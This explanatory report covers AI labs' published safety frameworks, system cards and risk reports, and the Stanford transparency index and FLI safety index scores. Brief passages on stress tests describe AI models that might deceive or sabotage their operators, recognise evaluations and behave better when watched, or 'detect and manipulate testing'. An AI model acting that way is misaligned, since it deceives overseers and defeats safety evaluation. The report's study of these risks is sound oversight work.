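# Transparency ratings of AI labs, and what their published safety frameworks and stress tests disclose

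## What AI labs publish about safety, and what a rating can measure

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs publish documents about how dangerous their models could become and what they do about it. Independent groups at universities and non-profits use these documents to rate the labs, so that regulators, investors and journalists can compare them.

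Most of the evidence behind the ratings comes from the companies themselves. It still has some value, but a company could earn a good score by writing carefully about safety, even if its safety work is less careful. To tell the difference, readers need some knowledge of what the documents are and who vouches for them.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It states which risks the company tracks, what thresholds it sets, and what it promises to do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework ahead of the models it will apply to and revises it over time. Almost every company has its own name for its framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)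 lists seven such names, followed by "and others".

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or take some other action. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

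METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven discussed elicitation, which is testers' use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. These counts include every framework with a relevant passage, however vague.

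A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is the document a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes what the model can do, how it performed in the developer's safety tests and what safeguards apply to it. OpenAI describes its system cards as "detailed reports" on the new frontier systems it deploys. By February 2025 it could list five from about the previous nine months, including those for the reasoning model o1 and the video generator Sora.

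Risk reports are newer and rarer. In a risk report, a company makes its case for how much overall risk its models pose, given their capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. The report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that the company thinks adds significantly to certain risks. Anthropic's own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and normally decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic may redact passages for legal, commercial, privacy or public-safety reasons, but it commits to acknowledging each redaction.

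The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February 2026 and ends its summary with risk ratings. Anthropic rated the risk from AI speeding up research on its own as "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons of that sort, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The ratings have no probabilities attached, so readers have to work out from the argument how low "very low" is.

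Finally, some labs publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its version a Constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Labs don't publish these documents at a fixed point in the release cycle, and the documents describe what a lab intends rather than what it has found. Anyone with an account can talk to the model and compare its behaviour with the specification, whereas outsiders have no similar way to check a promise about when to halt a training run.

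### Where they came from

The earliest precursor to these safety documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. It was a short document to accompany a trained model, and it covered the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, but not weapons or sabotage.

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani says the companies with the strongest models were becoming less open. OpenAI had said it would not be transparent about most aspects of GPT-4. In October 2023, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten companies on how much they disclosed. Anthropic had published the first safety framework a month earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had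 published their own by spring 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) treats these three frameworks as the templates for later ones.

On 21 May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea. Each promised governments that it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

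*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, is fairly demanding in places. Companies are to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples. They are also to state in advance what happens when a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

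The transparency commitments are weaker. Companies promise to be open about how they carry all this out, except where openness would increase risk or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text doesn't name anyone outside the company to decide when these exceptions apply, though companies should still share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so on a literal reading a company could comply by saying that none do.

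The commitments are voluntary, and companies followed through unevenly. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still showed seven signatories without a framework in March 2025. By December NVIDIA had published one, which left six on METR's list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then, so twelve of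 twenty had done roughly what they signed up for.

The first legal duties followed in the European Union and California in 2025 and 2026, with the safety framework as the basic document in both. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy.

### Stress tests

A threshold has no effect unless somebody measures whether a model has reached it. Stress tests measure this. The term covers any test designed to make a model or its safeguards fail.

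In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it, such as planning a cyberattack. In safeguard red-teaming, they attack the protections around the model, for instance by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its refusals and filters. In an alignment stress test, they put the model in a situation where deceiving or sabotaging its operators would serve some goal, and watch what it does. Labs do not use these terms consistently. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "model evaluations" for "a range of methods", so "we evaluated the model" conveys little without more detail.

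Flawed stress tests can make a model look safer than it is. If elicitation is weak, testers see only part of what the model can do, and a determined attacker may later find the rest. A model might also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic states in its policy that it can't offer guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

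### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can pay for access to a released model and probe it, but outsiders can't see the training run that produced it, the models a lab uses only in-house, or most of the data from the lab's tests. Labs have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A good set of questions about making a pathogen is itself a hazard, and a test loses its value once the answers leak into the training data of later models. Some of the secrecy just protects trade secrets, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

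Internal models matter for transparency because system cards come with releases. A lab that published only system cards could have a powerful unreleased model that no document mentions. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of its February report, internally before releasing it, as it did with its other frontier models. A lab can also keep a model in-house permanently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the top of Anthropic's public line, and that the company did not plan to release. Axios knew about the model because Anthropic had disclosed it in its latest risk report.

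Even specialists rely on public documents unless a company gives them access to more. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it separated the public evidence from the nonpublic information Anthropic had chosen to share. The public evidence consisted of the report, the system card, outside research and METR's own measurements of the model. Most raters have only public evidence, and few have measurements of their own to add.

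### Disclosure, practice and outcome

A rating can measure a company's disclosure (what it says it does), its practice (what it actually does), or the outcome (how safe the result is). These are easy to confuse because a single number labeled "safety" could refer to any of them.

Suppose a company announces that it tested its new model for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable.

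If the company publishes only the announcement, an outsider knows that it is willing to put the claim on record. That is some evidence for the claim, since employees could contradict a false one and a regulator might one day ask about it. But "tested" could mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or months of work with biologists, and the outsider doesn't know which result would have counted as a failure. A reader who stops at the summary table of Anthropic's February report is in a similar position. Anthropic writes there that evaluations show Claude Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge". It gives its reasoning in the body of the report, but many people will read only the table.

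If a company publishes its methods and results in enough detail, readers can challenge its conclusions. According to METR's summary, Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, included uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices; a check on how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate; and LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. For an uplift trial, a reader would want to know how many people took part, what the comparison group could use, who did the grading, and whether the company set its pass mark beforehand. If eight novices with the model did no better than eight without it, for example, the trial could rule out only a very large effect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" would give the reader little information.

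That is a big improvement, because the outsider can now judge whether the test could have found a danger. They still have to trust the company that the test ran as described, that it used the same model customers got, and that nobody left out a less flattering result.

Finally, if an outsider repeats the test and gets the same result, misreporting becomes an unlikely explanation, and so do many honest mistakes. Anyone can run LAB-Bench, but an uplift trial costs far more, and an outsider without special access would have to test the public product, whose filters may hide what the underlying model can do. Repeating a test also doesn't correct flaws in its design. If the questions measure textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill, a matching result only confirms how much textbook knowledge the model has.

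None of this shows whether the model makes an attack more likely, which depends on how well the filters hold, whether somebody steals the model, what rival models offer and how many people want to try. Catastrophes of this kind are too rare to yield statistics, so a claim about the outcome has to be argued from other evidence, and the argument can be poor even when the company has published it in full. For example, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low", but in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's reviewers said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. They could think this and still agree that the risk is low.

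A lab's practice can also come to differ from what it has disclosed without anybody lying. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among the protections on its stronger models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not cover a large body of traffic, as Anthropic itself disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A rater who gave credit for the filters based on the company's description could not have known how much traffic ran without them.

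Checking whether a lab follows its safety framework requires a reviewer with access to the lab and commitments specific enough to be broken. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review about once a year to see whether it kept to its own main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would be difficult at most labs because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, companies tend to use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly.

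Disclosure is much easier to score, because a rater only has to check whether the information is there. The Stanford-led transparency index works this way, and its makers acknowledge that a company still gets the point if it discloses that it does not pay its workers a living wage.

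## Counting disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure with 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other products build on, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The questions cover how a company made its model, what the model can do and what happens once people use it. A company gets one point for each question on which it discloses enough, for a total score out of 100.

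The index, housed at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Its home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still showed the December edition in July 2026, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared since. The latest scores therefore describe models that are now more than a year old.

### How a company gets its score

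*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, paid human labour, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators concern use, including who uses the model, what the company forbids, how it handles reports of misuse and whether it protects whistleblowers.

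In April 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report covering every indicator for its flagship model. Seven agreed. The team considered six others too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself from what they had already published. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and have no score. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

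Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. Their scores matched in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases, and they settled the other 138 by discussion.

Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and calls. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained nearly ten points, about a quarter of the final average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Companies could also add information at this stage, so the gains don't necessarily mean that the first scores were careless.

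To earn the point for computing hardware, for example, a company must disclose "the amount and type of hardware" it mainly used to build the model. In 2024 Meta answered "16000 NVIDIA A100s", which gives both. In 2025 it answered, for Llama 4, that training had taken 7.38 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single chip) on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The newer answer gives the type of chip and is arguably a better guide to the scale of the training run than a count of chips would be. But it doesn't show how much hardware was used, since 7.38 million hours could be 10,000 chips running for a month or 100,000 running for three days. Wan and colleagues list the change as a partial regression.

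AI21 Labs also became vaguer on this question. In 2024 it disclosed 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The team noted the loss of precision but did not change the score. Because scoring is all-or-nothing, a company can keep its point despite giving much less detail. It can also lose the point even if it gives useful information of a slightly different kind.

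The team also accepts only official company statements as evidence. That keeps rumours out of the scores, but nobody goes to count the chips.

### The December 2025 scores

The table gives all thirteen scores and who wrote each report, as listed by Stanford CRFM (2025). The last column is the total for the five indicators on risks and the five on safeguards that the company builds into the model, calculated from the team's published percentages.

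| Company | Model | Score | Report written by | Risk and safeguard points (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | company | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | company | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | company | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | index team | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | company | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | company | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | company | 7 |
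| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | index team | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | company | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | index team | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | index team | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | index team | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | index team | 0 |

The mean score is 40.69. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into a top group of three (average 78), a middle group of seven from Anthropic down to Alibaba (average 36), and a bottom group of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI (average 15).

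None of the top three competes to build the most capable model. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which Wan and colleagues think partly explains their scores. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risk, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from, which ordinary chatbot users rarely do.

The big American labs have similar totals. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one. The last column, which covers risks and safeguards, separates these labs better than the total does. OpenAI came seventh overall but ties with Anthropic for second place in that column, where Google has three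 points and Meta has one.

Most of the missing points are upstream, where companies averaged 9.2 out of 34. IBM earned all 34, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed training data. Only IBM and Writer gave the cost of building their models, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Companies have reason to withhold details about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about computing power because of competition. The companies whose models probably took the most computing power to train disclose the least about it.

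IBM's lead deserves extra scrutiny because CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with IBM and Google. The team declares the partnerships in the paper and states that they did not affect the scoring. It has also published the companies' reports, so readers can examine each of IBM's answers.

### What companies disclose about their tests

Nearly every company publishes test results of some kind, but far fewer publish what an outsider would need in order to judge them.

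| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties hired to assess risk | 5 |
| Evidence on how well safeguards work | 3 |
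| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Only four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published risk results with the model, while twelve published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference, which is that good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue the company that made it.

The zero for train-test overlap matters for every capability score that companies advertise, because a model that met the questions in training may just be remembering the answers. The developer can measure the overlap because it has the training data, but outsiders mostly can't. Dangerous-capability tests have the same weakness when their questions are public, though the error would usually make the model look more dangerous than it is.

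Repeating a test requires the exact code and prompts, because small differences in setup can change the result substantially. In earlier editions, the team had no clear standard for reproducibility. For 2025, it required companies to release both the code and the prompts. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for capabilities, and only IBM did so for risks. When Anthropic or OpenAI reports a risk result, the index awards a point for it even though readers can't rerun the test.

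Eight companies describe the safeguards they add after the main training, and five of them match the safeguards to particular risks. Only three of those five (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish any measurement of whether the safeguards work.

### Did transparency really fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, also published by Stanford University (2025), but cautioned readers that the criteria had changed. By April 2026, some coverage omitted this caveat. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the two averages simply as a decline in disclosure.

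Three things changed between the editions besides the companies' behaviour.

The indicators changed most. Of the 100, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

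The set of companies also changed, with four joining (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) and five leaving. Every company scored in 2024 wrote its own report, but in 2025 the index team wrote six of the thirteen.

Nine companies appear in both editions, and six of them appear in all three:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
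| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score came from turnover in the companies rated. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only six points on average, from 55.3 in 2024 to 49.2 in 2025, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports. The other seven fell by about two points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

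That last comparison is too favorable, because IBM's large gain raises the average. Five of the seven scored lower, and their median dropped from 56 to 41. But the questions were harder, so a company that changed nothing might have lost points. The averages can't show whether the companies became less transparent.

Comparing a company's answers to the same question over time works better. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation used for training (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, and a rough estimate of carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these and pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped giving the size of its training data.

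OpenAI described in detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, including automated detection, human review, warnings, suspensions and bans. Its o3 system card contains little about enforcement beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

Stricter criteria can't explain these losses. But these are selected examples, so they don't show whether companies lost more than they gained.

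Islam and Zaman (2026) give a better count in *What Carries Forward?*. They applied 24 indicators from the 2025 index, all about pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text), to 41 entries for old and new models. Each entry is a release or a group of variants. They used ChatGPT for a provisional pass, and both of them checked the results. They used only the developers' own documents, so the results didn't depend on whether a company was willing to fill in the index's form.

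In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Developers lost credit for 38 disclosures and gained it for 28. DeepSeek's models fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over successive releases. Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but Meta never again published the breakdown of named data sources that it had given for the first Llama.

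The audit covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so it contains nothing on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Islam and Zaman also carried an old disclosure forward only if the developer stated that it still applied, so some of the "losses" may be facts that developers did not repeat. Still, their count and the same-question comparisons both suggest a modest decline in what companies disclose about building their models, far smaller than 17 points.

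### What raises a score

Companies seem to score much higher when they write their own reports. In 2025, the seven that did so averaged 54, and the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25.

Part of this gap arises because a company that fills in the form can reveal information it had never published, which the team could not have found by searching. This matters most for the upstream indicators. On 59% of them, only company-written reports earned a point.

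But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes to the model. Participants averaged 4.6 out of six and non-participants 3.5. Non-participants do look somewhat less open, but the difference is much smaller than two to one. This suggests that a good part of the gap comes from taking part, though six indicators are weak evidence.

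The 2024 edition supports the same conclusion. The team asked companies for reports for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points. Some disclosures were modest, such as several companies' clarifications that they used no human labour to create training data. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

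This is probably the best evidence that the index does some good, because companies published things they would otherwise have withheld. It also makes the scores harder to compare, since a low score may reflect either secrecy or an unreturned form. That problem is growing. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% for 2025.

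Anthropic wrote no report in 2025 but engaged extensively with the index team afterwards, and it still scored highest of the big labs. On 27 indicators it gave the same reply, that the information was proprietary. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and sometimes explained why. It wrote that figures for computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods when combined with other details, and might also help attackers. Neither reply earns a point, but outsiders can at least dispute Google's reasons.

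A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information. If a cloud provider holds the energy figures, for example, the developer gets the point for saying so and naming the provider. This is fair to the developer but leaves the reader without the figures. This rule may explain why Writer got full marks on usage data and IBM got four points out of five, even though both companies say they lack key information from customers about how people use their models.

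Legal requirements could raise scores even if developers won't disclose more voluntarily. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this to lift the scores from 2026 onwards. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, they could find no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers, mostly smaller open-source projects, and gave four of them a passing grade, so the work is evidently manageable for a small team.

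### What a score of 95 means

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, but readers can infer very little about catastrophic risk from it. Every indicator carries the same weight, so disclosing a training run's water use counts as much as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would hold a model back.

IBM finished 49 points ahead of Anthropic, and 31 of those points come from the upstream domain. Much of what IBM disclosed there matters to copyright holders, data workers and people concerned about energy use, but it would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a model could help make a weapon. Computing power is a partial exception, since it roughly indicates how capable a model is.

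IBM also leads on the ten risk and safeguard indicators. For the indicator on risk evaluation, it gave its model's scores on a test called ATTAQ, where higher scores are better. The model got 0.87 for deception, 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaking personal information, with similar scores for explicit content, harmful information, violence and substance abuse. But none of the seven scores directly measures whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen or break into a network, or whether it would sabotage its operators. The scores are for Granite 3.0, although the model listed for scoring in the index is Granite 3.3.

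IBM also earned the point for risk thresholds, even though in December 2025 it was among the companies without a framework for severe risks. It could do so because the indicator covers any threshold at which a company considers a risk too high, whatever the risk.

IBM may have little to report, because a language model that cost about $10 million to build probably lacks most of the capabilities the safety frameworks cover. In that case, IBM's score reflects how fully the company describes a fairly harmless product. This mismatch between overall score and risk disclosure dates from the first edition. Fortune (2023) noted that Hugging Face, which came second that year with 53, had scored 0% on both risks and mitigations.

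Wan and colleagues present transparency as a way to improve corporate governance, reduce harm to society and increase competition, among other aims, and they do not present the index as a safety rating. When the index launched in 2023, Stanford HAI said it should serve academics who rely on commercial models for research, policymakers who want to write sensible rules, and consumers who need to know a model's limits or seek redress. IBM's answers would be useful to most of these people. The objection therefore applies mainly to anyone who reads the ranking as a list of the safest companies.

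The Foundation Model Transparency Index also aims to change how companies behave, and it cites the gains by IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that it can. Results among the big labs are more mixed. Compared with 2023, and on a test that is now harder, Amazon is up 27 points, Anthropic is up 10 and Google is up one, while OpenAI is down 13 and Meta, which led the first edition, is down 23.

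## Grades from an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The Stanford index counts disclosures and does not rate how safe a company is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, asks a panel of experts to judge companies' safety and publishes the results as school grades from A+ to F. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), titled Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and is the fourth since late 2024. Anthropic came first with a C+.

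### How the panel arrives at a grade

The index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The Future of Life Institute chose them based on their rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

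Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a heading with a definition and a set of facts about every company, rather than a yes-or-no question like Stanford's.

Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its flagship model. Current Harms (nine) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers the published policies, with indicators taken from the non-profit SaferAI. Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Three of the four Governance and Accountability indicators concern whistleblowing. Only some of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern sharing information. The overall grade therefore combines disclosure, practice and outcomes, so a model's benchmark results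 and the wording of its maker's policies both affect it.

The institute also sent each company a survey on 20 April. It gives the number of questions as 35 in its report and 34 in the survey itself. Most are multiple-choice, and 16 are about whistleblowing. Companies may skip questions, and the institute asks them to leave out confidential information because it plans to publish every answer. The survey can therefore reveal facts that a company hasn't yet published, but probably not those it wants to keep secret.

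Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The previous edition also had five respondents, according to the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Since then xAI has dropped out and Meta appears to have joined.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. The institute also asked which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Meta, but not OpenAI, ticked the option for misleading outsiders about AI capabilities, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. OpenAI's omission is significant because an employee may be the only person able to notice such a discrepancy.

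Seven reviewers received the evidence on 3 June. Five are AI researchers at universities, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain. The grading sheets describe what each letter should mean but set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could base most of a Risk Assessment grade on outside testing while another barely considered it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The four indicators on existential safety therefore together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

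### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
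| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text is inconsistent with its table in two places. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. It also gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one passage, but a C in the table. The table is more reliable, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

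The letter grades and the scores don't quite match either. On the institute's scale, Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3 (C+), 2.7 (B-), 2.7 (B-), 1.3 (D+), 3.0 (B) and 3.3 (B+). They average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

The likely explanation is rounding. The Future of Life Institute describes the letter values as "grade boundaries", and it seems to round every score down to the nearest one. Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. If the institute also rounds domain averages down, but calculates the overall score before rounding, then the average of the domain letters should always be lower than the overall score. It is lower for all nine companies, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai).

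A letter grade can hide a fairly large difference or exaggerate a tiny one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, which covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, although the institute reports that OpenAI leads. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. That downgrade doesn't mean much. If four reviewers had graded each domain, lowering three of OpenAI's 24 grades by one step would have reduced its score by about 0.04, more than the actual drop.

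Averaging also hides disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The same lack of information can lead to a low grade or a more lenient one. The Stanford team published how often its scorers agreed, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that the panel split between B and D.

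### What counts as sharing information

The "Information Sharing and Public Messaging" domain most resembles a transparency rating, and its ten indicators are varied. Anthropic's B+ in this domain is the highest grade in the table.

| Indicator | What earns credit | Companies with something to show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Publishing the standing instructions given to a deployed model | Anthropic, xAI |
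| Behaviour specification | Publishing a detailed account of how the model should behave | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Submitting a safety report, which the OECD publishes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI signed one chapter |
| Seoul commitments | Signing them and publishing a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI; Z.ai and Mistral only signed |
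| The institute's survey | Answering it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |
| Superintelligence statement | Endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now | Z.ai's chief executive; a few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Serious incidents | Committing to notify governments and publishing incident reports | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published misuse reports |
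| Extreme risks | Leaders speaking publicly about catastrophic harm | Anthropic most consistently |
| Policy engagement | Taking part in making AI safety law | Anthropic endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois, OpenAI the one in Illinois |

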